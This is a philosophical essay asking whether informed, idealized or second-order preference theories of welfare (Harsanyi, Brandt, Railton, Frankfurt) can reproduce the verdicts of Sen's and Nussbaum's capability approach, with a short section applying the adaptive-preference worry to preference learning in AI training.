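# Do informed or idealized preferences already capture what capabilities add?

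## Capabilities, preferences and what it would mean for one to capture the other

The capability approach is a framework for judging how well people's lives are going, and how fair their social arrangements are, mainly by what people are actually able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began to develop it in the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and many others have since built on it. Sen meant it partly as an objection to the approach of welfare economists, who have more often asked how far people get what they prefer. Philosophers and economists still dispute whether the objection holds when those preferences are well informed, reflective, or otherwise better than the ones people happen to have. If it does not, the idea of capabilities may be little more than a useful reminder of what sensible people want.

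### Functionings, capabilities and capability sets

A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Ingrid Robeyns gives the example of her sister inviting her on a trip. She stays at home because she wants to do something else, so she has the capability to go on the trip without the functioning. Now suppose she stays for a friend's birthday dinner on the same weekend and cannot do both. Her capability set is all the combinations of functionings open to her, so it includes the trip without the dinner and the dinner without the trip, but not the two together. A neighbour who goes to the same dinner because she could never have afforded the trip has the same functioning, chosen from a smaller set.

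A legal right to do something does not guarantee the capability to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport. Money does not guarantee it either. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines two poor people. The richer one buys and eats more food but is more undernourished, because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen concludes that the standard of living is a matter of the life one leads and can lead, and that goods are only means to it.

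Sen has declined to draw up a definite list of the capabilities that matter most. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, proposes ten: life of normal length; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason, which means forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on one's own plans; affiliation with others on terms of respect; concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She holds that a decent society must bring every citizen above a threshold in all ten, and that plenty of one cannot make up for the lack of another. Society owes people these opportunities, but they remain free not to use them. Her argument for the list starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity, and she says that the approach does not rest on the satisfaction of existing preferences.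 She offers the list as a basis for political principles and does not claim that it describes everything that makes a life go well.

### Preference satisfaction and its three versions

Preference satisfaction theories of welfare hold that getting what one prefers is what makes one better off. A preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied. The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli stresses in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) that, on this view, satisfaction constitutes welfare. Some economists and philosophers hold the weaker view that preferences are evidence of welfare, reliable when people are seeking their own benefit and judge it well.

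Fumagalli separates three versions of the theory according to which preferences count: those the person has now, those she could readily come to have, or those she would have if she were perfect. A woman might draw water from a nearby well, not knowing it is contaminated, and prefer that water to treated water from a tap farther away.

On the actual version, only the preferences she happens to have count, and she prefers the well. A defender can reply that she also prefers, much more strongly, not to fall ill, so the well water satisfies a weak preference and frustrates a stronger one. This reply works only if she does have the stronger preference.

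On the informed version, the preferences that count are those she can form with accurate information and considered judgement. If somebody tells her about the contamination and she thinks it over, her new preference is the one that matters. On the ideal version, the preferences that count are those she would have with complete information and flawless reasoning. Both versions also require some consistency, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. The informed version requires less information, reasoning and consistency, and lets a partly informed and partly inconsistent preference count. Both versions set conditions on how she arrives at a preference and how it fits with her others, but not on what it is a preference for.

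A woman with complete information would have no use for a kit that tests water, but the kit can still be useful to the actual woman. Idealizing theorists therefore commonly ask what her idealized self would want for her as she is. Some critics doubt that a being with complete information would be enough like her for its wishes to bear on her good. Fumagalli accepts that the ideal version is untenable and defends the informed one. Here, "idealized preferences" covers both, along with preferences that survive reflection in some other sense.

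### The critique in its simplest form

People who expect little may want little, so satisfying their wants can leave them badly off. Sen's lecture gives the examples of the battered slave, the broken unemployed, the hopeless destitute and the tamed housewife, who "may have the courage to desire little". He argues that people adjust their desires to what they think feasible, because wanting what one cannot have is painful. A poor person's weak desire for schooling may therefore reflect only a lack of hope, and anyone who compares people by the strength of their desires will overestimate how well off the deprived are.

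In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes talking with severely malnourished women in a desert village outside Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. She says that before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, the women apparently felt no anger about their situation and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. This is weak evidence by itself, because it rests on a visitor's impression of what the women had felt earlier. But if the impression is right, the women had no strong earlier wish for better conditions that a defender of actual preferences could appeal to. Philosophers call preferences like these adaptive, meaning that a lack of better options has shaped them, often without the person noticing.

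Sen's lecture contains two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is that desire can be distorted, which he says makes it a poor guide to what a person "would value on serious and fearless reflection". That wording lets his opponents agree with him and propose to count exactly what she would value on such reflection. The village example seems to support them, since the women changed their minds once they learned more.

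The other argument is about the order of explanation. It is natural to say "I desire this because I value it" and odd to say "I value this because I desire it". Sen thinks that, apart from special cases such as satisfying curiosity, desire follows from valuing and does not create value. If he is right, better information does not help, because a well-informed desire is no more a source of value than an ignorant one. A defender of informed preferences needs a different reply, perhaps that the oddity arises only in the first person. When I choose, I look at the features of the thing I want, but a theorist who asks why having it is good for *me* may still answer that I want it. Sen grants that another person's desire can be a good ground for us to value its fulfilment, though largely because it is evidence of what she values.

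### Why the critique reaches preference learning

Developers of AI assistants use people's preferences directly in training. In preference learning, they collect different answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer. They then fit a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a numerical score, so that the scores predict people's choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that the most common assumption is that people choose noisily but in line with some underlying utility. The probability of choosing option *c* is proportional to exp(β·U(*c*)), where U(*c*) is the option's utility and β measures how reliably people pick the better option. With two answers and β set to 1, an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, the developers adjust the assistant until it tends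 to produce high-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a variant called direct preference optimization, they skip the separate reward model and train the assistant on the comparisons themselves. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a position paper from June 2026, still describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the dominant approach.

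That procedure does not separate what a rater would prefer after reflection from what she has learned to settle for. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies Sen's point to AI and warns that a system guided by people's preferences may act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. For example, an underpaid worker who takes her wage for granted might compare two answers to a question about living on it. One offers budgeting tips, and the other adds that she may have a legal claim to equal pay. If she prefers the first, the scores will favor it. The critique has less force for most of what assistants do, since a preference between two summaries of a tax form has little to do with anyone's hopes, and the raters are often not the users. It matters when a request touches on how somebody lives. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that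 an AI system can help produce the preference it then satisfies.

### What "capture" can mean

The claim that idealized preferences already capture what capabilities add could be a claim about verdicts, about explanations or about guidance.

Two standards agree in their verdicts if they always give the same answer about whether a person is well or badly off. Nussbaum's list covers only basic entitlements, while a preference theorist can rank lives down to the choice of washing powder, so the comparison has to be confined to cases that both standards cover. They agree in their explanations if they also give the same reason why a thing is good for a person. Fumagalli draws the corresponding line between enumerative theories of welfare, which specify only what is good for people, and explanatory theories, which specify what makes it good. They agree in their guidance if a legislator, a doctor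 or an AI developer would do the same things by following either one, with the information she can really get.

A preference theorist and Nussbaum can agree about who is worse off and still disagree about why. Suppose that every woman in the village would want clean water, given accurate information and time to think. Both would then agree that each woman is worse off without access to it. The preference theorist's reason is that she would want it. Nussbaum's is that health and adequate nourishment belong to a life worthy of human dignity, and that the women's wanting them helps to confirm this. If one more woman learns all the facts, reflects on them and still does not care about clean water, the preference theorist's reason for securing her access no longer applies, but Nussbaum's does. Whether the two agree about who is worse off in *every* case depends on whether there could be such a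 woman, and much of the dispute is about that.

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum writes that an approach built on informed desire would probably yield much the same list as hers, and she thinks this convergence is important. But she reached her list by an independent argument, and she thinks it more fruitful to start from an account of central goods than to derive them from a procedure for improving desires.

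Two standards can reach the same verdicts and still guide action differently. An official can count wells and weigh children, but she cannot observe what the villagers would prefer after reflection, so a capability standard and an idealized-preference standard may require her to do different things even if their verdicts are identical. People who disagree about what welfare is may also recommend the same policy. Someone who regards preferences merely as evidence of welfare may consult the same surveys as someone who thinks they constitute it, and reach the same recommendation.

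### The positions

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher Richard Brandt hope to capture what capabilities add by correcting preferences for false beliefs and bad reasoning. Others look to second-order desires, or desires about what to desire, because a person may wish she wanted more than she does. Economists who study preferences over menus, the sets of options a person can choose from, can assign value to an option that nobody chooses. One can also build a measure of capability from preferences by asking how well a person's options would satisfy the preferences she could easily have had. The economist Robert Sugden rejects the idea that each of us has a rational agent with coherent preferences hidden inside, and he judges arrangements by the opportunities they give people rather than by preference satisfaction.

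Defenders of an independent standard reply that some people go on accepting deprivation after reflection, and that their deprivation won't count as a loss under any theory built on their preferences. Sen's distinction between well-being and agency complicates both positions, since people also pursue goals that are not about their own lives. Nussbaum argues that any acceptable procedure for filtering preferences already contains a view of what is good. Her opponents can ask in return whether her list of capabilities has any authority apart from the informed endorsement of the people it is meant for. It is still unclear which requests an AI assistant should answer differently under the two standards, and which standard a developer could train on.

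## The case that informed preferences already reach the capability verdicts

People who define welfare by idealized preferences agree with Sen that a person can want too little. They think she is usually making a mistake, such as believing something false or reasoning badly, and that a theory of welfare should count what she would want without the mistake. If they are right, the capability verdicts follow from her own corrected preferences, and nobody has to draw up a list of what is good for her.

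The village near Mahabubnagar is a useful test because the women there changed their minds in several ways. They realized that they were short of food and clean water. They came to value things such as electricity, teachers and buses, whose absence had not seemed bad to them because they had never known anything else. They also came to see themselves as citizens with a right to something better, which Nussbaum treats as a separate stage of awareness. A method of correcting preferences might produce the change about food and water without the one about citizenship, so the changes are worth considering separately.

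### Correcting the facts

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), Harsanyi defends what he calls preference autonomy, the principle that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He accepts that people sometimes want things that are very bad for them, but he can make sense of this only as a conflict between what a person is trying to get and that person's own preferences at some deeper level. His later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medication B because he wrongly thinks it works better than A. We can say that Ron is mistaken without appealing to anything beyond his own wish to get well.

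Harsanyi therefore separates a person's manifest preferences from his true ones. Manifest preferences are those his behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those he would have if he had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Only true preferences count towards social utility, which Harsanyi thinks morality should maximize, and he excludes sadism, envy and malice even where they are true preferences. In the later paper he renames true preferences "informed preferences", which is confusing because they are what Fumagalli calls ideal preferences. He also replaces the condition about states of mind with a requirement that the preference be genuine, which rules out compulsions and self-deception.

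In the village, the condition about facts accounts for much of the change in preferences. Suppose someone tells a woman that her children are malnourished and that the water makes them ill. If she already wants them to be healthy, she is in Ron's position, and her preferences about food and water change as soon as she believes what she hears. So the verdict on food and water changes at the first and least controversial filter. Nussbaum points out that the economist Christopher Bliss, who otherwise makes people's own preferences the measure of their standard of living, accepts this correction. He says that people in a poor country may not realize how unhealthy they are, but an expert will.

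Careful reasoning can lead people to new preferences. A woman who wants healthy children and learns that there is a clinic a bus ride away can work out that she wants the bus. It is less clear that reasoning would lead her to value schooling or electricity for their own sake if she has no idea what life with them is like.

The change about citizenship is harder still. A woman can know everything about her water and still think that making demands of officials is not for people like her. Fear, or a habit of thinking herself unimportant, may hinder rational choice, but Harsanyi doesn't say which states of mind he means. Nussbaum replies that requiring freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth would take Harsanyi far from his starting point.

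### Do informed people want what is on the list?

We cannot observe what someone would want if she knew more. Harsanyi suggests inferring it from her other preferences, as with Ron, or from what knowledgeable people want. If most people who have experienced a benefit value it highly, it is reasonable to assume that someone with no interest in it would value it too if she were better informed.

Harsanyi can assume this because he thinks human beings have much the same basic desires. His list includes health, physical and economic security, freedom to control one's own life, suitable work, the development of one's abilities, love and friendship, children, knowledge, the enjoyment of beauty, ordinary pleasures and worthwhile accomplishments. Most of Nussbaum's ten capabilities have some counterpart on this list, though it does not name political participation or concern for other species. The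 overlap is probably the best evidence for the defenders' claim, since Harsanyi and Nussbaum reach such similar lists from opposite starting points.

But Harsanyi says that people's priorities among these desires differ, even when they are fully informed. Suppose the government offers each household cash in place of a clinic, and a well-informed woman prefers the cash. Harsanyi has no ground for saying that she would have been better off with the clinic. Nussbaum would still say that the village lacks something its people are entitled to. The two lists agree about what matters, but that doesn't guarantee agreement about whether a particular person has enough.

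Harsanyi also makes an exception for people who cannot take full advantage of a benefit, such as people who lack the education to enjoy great literature. This seems to be a problem for his view, because a capability theorist wants to count lack of education as a loss. I think he can handle it, but only by asking a different question. He discusses a person who does not like caviar now but would love it once he had trained his palate, and says this person's informed preference is for caviar with a trained palate. In the same way, we can ask whether a woman who cannot read would, if informed, prefer a life with both the education and the books.

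Harsanyi's theory also values freedom to choose, because people want it. His 1982 paper adds a utility *V* for free personal choice to the utility *W* of what people end up doing. If the best activity has a *W* of 100, another has 95, and having the choice is worth 6, then it is permissible to pick the second, since 95 + 6 is more than 100. Someone who has learned not to care about choosing is a harder case, since it is unclear why *V* should be large for her.

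Harsanyi's later paper answers Sen's point that we desire things because we value them, though he was replying to the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who held a similar view. Harsanyi concedes that, apart from impulses, we do want things because we think it would be good to have them. But he argues that we know it is good to have friends because we know from experience that they satisfy our needs, desires and interests. Friendship, he says, would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who could not enjoy each other's company. This seems right about friendship, but the mention of needs is awkward for him. People can need things they don't want, and if unmet needs in themselves make someone worse off, he has granted most of what the capability theorist claims.

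Using information alone has a more serious problem. Correct information is the same for everyone, so Harsanyi concludes that any remaining differences between people's informed preferences must come from innate drives, life experience and social influences. He says the effects of experience and social influence may be quite large. By his own account, then, the social influences that teach women to expect little can go on shaping a woman's preferences after she has learned all the facts. To reach the capability verdicts in such cases, he has to rely on the empirical claim that people share basic desires, which is very plausible for health and less so for a say in local government.

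He also accepts that we can only define someone's informed preferences by the best information *we* have. If she defines them herself, she uses the same beliefs that shaped her actual preferences, so her informed and actual preferences always coincide. A woman in the village and a visiting health worker would have disagreed about what the woman would want if informed, and nothing available to her would have shown her the mistake.

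### Removing mistakes that facts alone do not shift

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that some errors are too deep to be removed by simply stating the facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he proposed a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy. As Harsanyi describes it, the person repeatedly imagines, over some period and as vividly as possible, what would happen if she satisfied a desire and what would happen if she did not. Brandt rules out evaluative language, reward and punishment, the influence of anyone's prestige, and artificially induced feelings. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure or if the procedure would produce it.

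Nussbaum lists the four kinds of mistake that Brandt expects the procedure to remove:

- Some desires depend on false beliefs, such as a woman's belief that her family is adequately nourished.
- Some rest on generalizing from untypical examples. A woman who has met one useless health visitor might want nothing to do with any of them.
- Some are attitudes that a culture passes on and that experience of the thing itself would not have produced. Brandt's examples are aversions to garbage collecting and to marrying someone of another race, religion or nationality. Shame about making demands of officials might be another.
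- Some are exaggerated because of early deprivation. Brandt cites a newspaper letter about a wealthy man who grew up fatherless in the Depression and still eats stale bread and buys second-hand clothes to save for his old age.

The last of these is the opposite of the problem in the village. The saver wants too much of what he once lacked, and laboratory rats that have gone hungry also hoard food. Sen worries about people who have always lacked something and want too little of it. Brandt's definition can still cover them, because it includes desires that the procedure would *produce*. If vivid and repeated reflection would make a woman want schooling for her daughters, that desire counts even though she has never felt it.

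So Brandt's procedure may go further than Harsanyi's facts. It could plausibly bring about the change regarding electricity and teachers and weaken the shame that keeps someone from complaining. But the government programme is poor evidence that it would. Nussbaum says the programme was based on an idea of good human functioning, and Brandt forbids evaluative language and the use of one's prestige. If the women began to protest partly because an official told them they deserved better, we don't know what they would have wanted after Brandt's procedure.

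It is also unclear why the desires that result from the procedure should determine what is good for a person. Harsanyi gives the example of a drug addict whose craving survives cognitive psychotherapy. On Brandt's definition the craving is rational, even if the addict has concluded that he would be much better off without it. Harsanyi finds this unacceptable and would go by the addict's considered judgement. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes a related objection, that the procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational from irrational ones. This matters for adaptation, because a woman who has wanted little for forty years might judge that her life would be better with clean water nearby and still not want it. Harsanyi would go by her judgement, whereas Brandt would go by her lack of desire.

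### Advice from a better-informed self

In Peter Railton's version of the theory, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation while fully and vividly informed and free of errors in thinking and in choosing means to his ends (quoted in Loeb 1995). Philosophers call this an ideal advisor account. Murphy (1999) notes that Railton's view, unlike Brandt's and Henry Sidgwick's earlier one, uses desires about what to desire. It also needs more information than Brandt's, which requires only "established facts".

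A fully informed woman may want things for the actual woman that she does not need herself, such as a kit for testing water or a nutrition class. She would also know if the actual woman cannot read the forms or is afraid of the local officials, and might want her to go to them with her neighbours. An ideal advisor can therefore recommend education and support as well as water. She also knows what it is like to live as someone who can make claims on a government, which is the kind of knowledge that might bring about the change regarding citizenship. This filter has the best chance of the three of giving Nussbaum's verdict on everything in the village. Whether it *must* do so depends on what the woman would still care about once she was fully informed.

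### Why full information may be too much

A fully informed advisor may still be unable to judge which of two lives is better for someone, because she has to know what each is like from the inside. A village woman, for example, might live without ever doubting the customs she grew up with, or she might become a local organizer who fights them. Part of what the first life is like is not having had the doubts. If the advisor samples the lives in turn, what she learns from one will affect how she experiences the other. If she forgets each before trying the next, she has to compare them from memory or report, which may not be vivid enough. David Sobel, whom Fumagalli cites, concluded in 1994 that the hope of assessing welfare from a fully informed vantage point is misguided.

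A similar problem arises about how the advisor should picture the facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, examines what Brandt's patient has to consider, but even a complete list of relevant facts would leave open how to present them. A table of infant deaths and a neighbour's account of losing a child might contain the same information but affect a woman very differently. Telling her to be vividly aware of that information does not settle which presentation to use.

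Another objection is that informed preferences may lack authority over the actual person. Loeb argued that my fully informed counterpart would be so different from me that it is hard to see why his motivations, even his wishes for me, should bear on my good. Connie Rosati argued similarly in 1995 that an actual person might not recognize the informed person's judgements as authoritative. Asking for the informed self's advice helps a little, and Sobel grants that it avoids confusing the informed self's interests with those of the ordinary one. But it leaves open why the actual woman should take that advice.

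One reply is that authority does not depend on recognition. Ron's doctor may still be right about his medication even if Ron does not recognize the doctor's authority. But the doctor is right about how to achieve something Ron already wants. The comparison with medicine is much weaker if the advisor wants different ends for me because of experiences I have never had, as may happen.

Adding information about what is good doesn't fix this either. If full information includes the true theory of welfare, then of course the advisor will want what is good for me, but we won't have learned what that is. Fumagalli takes this objection from the philosopher Sarch.

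### What the weaker standard loses

Fumagalli responds by giving up the ideal version. The objections above concern a person with complete information, he says, so they don't directly bear on a theory that requires only accurate information and considered judgement. Information and consistency come in degrees, and how much of each we should require may vary with the person and the choice. He also thinks we can find out what people's informed preferences are. Economists can ask people about hypothetical choices, check whether they would make the same choice again, and use factual questions with verifiable answers to see whether they understand their options.

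This works well for food and water. That verdict changed once the condition about facts was met, and few facts were needed. A health worker could explain them, check that the women understood, and ask what they wanted. Nussbaum reports that the women were happy with the improvements and would not choose to go back to their old way of life. No one had to imagine a fully informed being to learn that. The retreat doesn't weaken Fumagalli's position here, and it avoids the problem of authority, since the better-informed people were the women themselves.

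How much this weakens his case elsewhere depends on where Fumagalli sets the standard for informed preferences. One approach he defends, by the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, relies mostly on what people actually choose. In Bernheim's later version, a choice counts as a mistake only if it rests on a view of the options that conflicts with the information available to the person, and she would otherwise have picked something else that was open to her. Before the programme arrived, the women may have had neither the information nor a clean tap to choose, in which case they were not making a mistake on a strict reading of that test. Fumagalli's own definition is more generous, since it covers the preferences people are *able* to form on accurate information. But then we have to decide how much help to allow, because most people are able to form very different preferences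 given enough teaching.

Adaptation without ignorance is harder for informed-preference accounts to handle. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women got less pay for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She did not complain, because she knew that this was how things were and would be. She was not missing any facts about her wages, so more information may not change her preferences.

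A good reply about Jayamma's wages needs no idealization. Harsanyi notes that calling one desire stronger than another can mean that it feels more intense, that it affects the person's behavior more, or that she would rather have it satisfied. A heavy smoker can crave cigarettes, go on smoking, and still prefer to quit. Harsanyi defines utility by preference, the third sense, while Sen's examples of people who have lost the courage to desire are largely about how strongly they feel. Jayamma did not yearn for equal pay, but she would presumably have taken it if the kiln had offered it for the same work. If so, she preferred it all along, and even a theory of actual preferences can count her low pay as a loss. I suspect this covers many of the cases that critics of preference satisfaction have in mind.

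The appeal to informed preferences doesn't obviously cover what happened at home. Jayamma's husband spent his earnings on himself and left her to support the children and do all the housework, and this did not strike her as wrong either. Suppose she thinks a man's wages are his to spend and would turn down an equal share if he offered it. Her preference need not rest on a false belief about the facts or conflict with her other preferences, so Fumagalli's conditions on information and consistency can leave it unchanged. He mentions adaptation only once, as a difficulty for actual preferences, and none of the five objections he answers is about it, though he says there are other objections.

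Brandt's procedure might change Jayamma's mind, because it is supposed to remove attitudes that people have only because their culture passed them on. But Nussbaum points out that an untutored child might also lack an aversion to cruelty, concern for the poor and a passion for justice. If we take away everything Jayamma learned from the people around her, we lose most of what she cares about, and it becomes hard to say the remaining preferences are hers. A defender could filter most people's preferences weakly and Jayamma's more strongly, but would then need a reason for treating her differently from, say, a nun who is happy to own nothing. The reason can't be that Jayamma has too little, because we were supposed to learn that from the filter.

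## Second-order desires and preferences about preferences

The nun and Jayamma both own little and both accept it, but they may differ in what they think of their own wants. The nun took her vows because she wanted to become someone who does not care about possessions. Jayamma didn't mind supporting her family alone, but nothing Nussbaum reports suggests that she ever wanted to become someone who doesn't mind. If people's welfare depends partly on which preferences they want to have, defenders of preference theories can treat the two women differently without first deciding that Jayamma has too little.

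A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. Someone can already have a meta-preference, whereas Harsanyi and Brandt ask what she would want after a correction that she may never undergo.

### Wanting to want

In an influential 1971 essay, reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson 1982), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not to have some desire a second-order desire. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he may arrange things so that he can't.

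More often, someone who wants to have a desire also wants to act on it, and Frankfurt calls a second-order desire of this kind a volition. He describes two addicts who both want the drug, both want to refrain, and both always give in. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to refrain. The other doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls the indifferent addict a wanton, and thinks a creature with no volitions about any of its desires is not a person.

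Sen came to a similar idea from economics. In "Rational Fools" (1977) he complained that economists give each person one preference ordering and expect it to describe her choices, her interests, her welfare and her view of what ought to be done. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asks (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). His alternative lets a person rank preference orderings as well as options. For example, three options can be strictly ordered in six ways, and a meta-ranking ranks those six orderings. A meta-ranking can be incomplete, since someone may know which ordering she would most like to have but have no opinion about the rest.

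### Three orderings for one woman

Imagine that Meera cannot read. On weekday evenings she can stay at home, go to a sewing circle, or go to a literacy class. She nearly always stays at home, because her husband grumbles when she goes out. Now and then she goes to the sewing circle, but never to the class. Leaving the grumbling aside, she would like the sewing circle most, because her friends are there, and the class least, because she expects to look foolish. But her sister looks forward to the class all day, and Meera wishes she did too.

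| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she chooses | home | sewing circle | class |
| What she wants | sewing circle | home | class |
| What she wants to want | class | sewing circle | home |

Judged by her choices, Meera is missing nothing, since she is at home. If we go by what she wants, she is missing evenings with her friends, which Nussbaum would also care about. Only her second-order desires put the class first, so only they support Nussbaum's view that a woman who cannot read and has no real chance to learn is badly off. Better information might not have led Meera to put the class first, since she may be right that she would be slow at first and that some of the others would laugh.

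The match isn't exact, because the capability verdict is about whether the class is really open to her. Suppose her husband stopped grumbling and the teacher made sure nobody laughed. If she still stayed home, Nussbaum would have no complaint, but Meera's wish to be like her sister would still be frustrated. Sending her to the class against her inclination wouldn't satisfy that wish either. She needs something more like what Lila Datania, a vegetable seller who makes videos in Ahmedabad, describes in a passage Nussbaum quotes. Datania says that poor women who see other poor women working as health workers on video conclude that they can learn about health too.

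Frankfurt thinks that nobody can want a desire to move her to act unless she already has that desire, which makes the example harder. If Meera has some wish to study but fear outweighs it, she can have a volition in his sense. If she has no wish to study, she can't, although she can still want to acquire that wish. Sen worries most about people who have no such wish, so defenders should probably rely on second-order desires in general and accept that some of them will be idle, like the doctor's curiosity.

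It is also hard to find out what Meera wants to want. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2011) gives each person two orderings of the same options, one self-centred and one reasoned, and asks what an observer can infer from that person's choices. Either ordering might explain a given choice, so the observer learns less than economists usually suppose. To get a usable result, Silva-Leander assumes that someone whose two orderings strictly conflict will choose both options. On that assumption, Meera's staying at home would imply that she doesn't wish she preferred the class, but she does.

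Commitments are better evidence of second-order desires. Nussbaum cites Jean Hampton and Gerald Dworkin for the view that people have preferences about their preferences, and perhaps preferences about those too. She adds that people also make commitments that conflict with their preferences, sometimes because they judge that their preferences will be unreliable. If Meera expects to lose her nerve and so promises her sister that she will come to the class on Tuesday, we have good reason to think she wants to want the class.

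Dworkin also stresses examining where one's desires came from, to make sure they are not merely the result of habit. A woman might have no opinion about reading and still object to having her evenings decided by fear of her husband. This meta-preference is about the source of her wants, and she could hold it without knowing anything about schools. Harsanyi would have to build freedom from fear into his definition of a rational state of mind, but this woman already wants it herself.

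### When the wish is adapted too

Deprivation can also shape what people want to want. Nussbaum begins her chapter on adaptation with Rabindranath Tagore's "Letter from a Wife", whose narrator says that women feel ashamed to be upset about the injustice they meet. A woman who feels this shame has some discontent and wants to be rid of it. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill argues that men wanted willing slaves, not forced ones, and so used education to teach women an ideal of character that consists in submission. A woman who accepts such an ideal accepts a view about what she should want.

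Suppose Meera's neighbour is hungry and wants a larger share of the family's food, but she thinks a good wife eats last and is ashamed of wanting more. What she wants agrees with the capability verdict, but what she wants to want conflicts with it. Theorists who always go by the higher-order preference will judge Meera's case correctly and her neighbour's incorrectly. They could choose the level that gives the right answer in each case, but to do that they would already need to know the right answer.

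Defenders can reply that the neighbour's shame isn't about her own good. Sen's meta-rankings can express moral views, including a willingness to sacrifice one's own interests for others. If the neighbour agrees that more food would be better for *her*, and only thinks that she owes it to her family to want less, a theory of her welfare can set the shame aside. This seems right for many women in her position. The reply doesn't help if she thinks that being a devoted wife is what makes her own life go well.

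Nussbaum herself supplies another reply, which is that adaptation has limits. She thinks desires for food, mobility, security, health and the use of reason are fairly permanent, and that culture can blunt them but not remove them altogether. If so, the neighbour's hunger will keep producing a desire for food, whatever she thinks of that desire. But that is a reason to trust her first-order desire, so it helps defend preferences, not meta-preferences.

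It may be better to distinguish general preferences from specific ones. The economist Gary Becker observed in his 1992 Nobel address that women and members of minorities often invest too little in their own education because they were raised to believe that they can't do certain things. Nussbaum comments that such a woman's preference for a flourishing life is not distorted, although false beliefs can distort her specific preference for leaving school early. This distinction works when the problem is a false belief about how to get a good life. It doesn't resolve the neighbour's case, because she also wants to flourish and thinks that eating last is part of flourishing.

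### Why the higher level should have authority

Even if nothing has distorted Meera's wish to want the class, we can ask why it should count for more than her dread of going. She might say that she endorses the wish. Then we can ask why her endorsement counts, and so on without end. Frankfurt thinks the series can stop without stopping arbitrarily. When someone commits herself decisively to one of her desires, he says, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, and no question about them remains.

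In "Free Agency", Watson replies that this *is* arbitrary. A second-order desire is just one more desire, so bringing it into a conflict only adds another competing desire. A person might be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. And if decisive commitment is what matters, she can commit herself directly to a course of action, which makes the hierarchy of desires unnecessary.

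Watson starts from judgements about what is worth doing. He says that people usually ask which course of action is best, not which of their desires should win, and that they often come to value things they hadn't wanted before. He defines a person's values as the principles and ends she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. On this account, Meera wants to want the class because she thinks learning to read is worthwhile. Her dread of the class doesn't express such a judgement, which is a reason to give it less weight.

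This gives defenders most of what they wanted from the hierarchy, but it brings them much closer to Sen, who argued that people desire things because they value them. Defenders can answer that valuing is a kind of wanting. Watson agrees in part, since he thinks valuing something involves wanting it in appropriate circumstances. But he also thinks it involves judging the thing to be good, and a capability theorist will ask what makes such a judgement correct. Watson also admits that his account, like Frankfurt's, doesn't deal with indoctrination. The citizens of *Brave New World* might have the wills they want to have and act on their values.

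Another way to stop the regress is to look at how someone arrived at her desires. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) separates Frankfurt's structural reply from a procedural one, which it associates with Dworkin and others. On a procedural view, Meera's wish might have authority because she has examined where it came from. But she has to examine it with attitudes she acquired in the same household, so the procedure is likely to work best for people whose upbringing taught them to question things.

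It is also unclear whether the higher-order desire is more truly hers. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) objects that hierarchical accounts don't properly separate the desires that are our own from those that should be. An alcoholic may sincerely wish that her desire to drink had no effect on her, yet that desire may still be central to who she is. Nussbaum finds something similar in Tagore's story "Haimanti", whose narrator loves and respects his wife but lets his parents mistreat her until she dies. At first he regards his love as his true feeling, but he later admits that ages of indoctrination are in his blood too. Nussbaum concludes that no autonomous person lies beneath his habits.

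Defenders don't have to win this argument about identity, because something can be good for Meera even if it isn't part of who she most truly is. But they do need an argument that satisfying her meta-preferences makes her better off, and Frankfurt doesn't provide one. He is writing about personhood and freedom of the will, and he allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought. The most promising argument is that a meta-preference is often good evidence of what someone values. On that argument, its authority depends on how well it reflects her values.

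### People with no opinion about their wants

Frankfurt accepts that adults sometimes act on desires about which they have no second-order volitions, and that someone whose second-order desires conflict may end up with no such volitions at all. Jayamma seems to have had no opinion of this kind about her husband's spending.

A health worker could ask her whether she would like to be a woman who stood up to her husband, and she might think it over and say yes. But the question might create the preference it was meant to reveal, and someone else might have asked whether she would like to be more patient with him. To avoid depending on who asks first, we could go by what she would say after thinking carefully about both questions, which is again an idealized preference.

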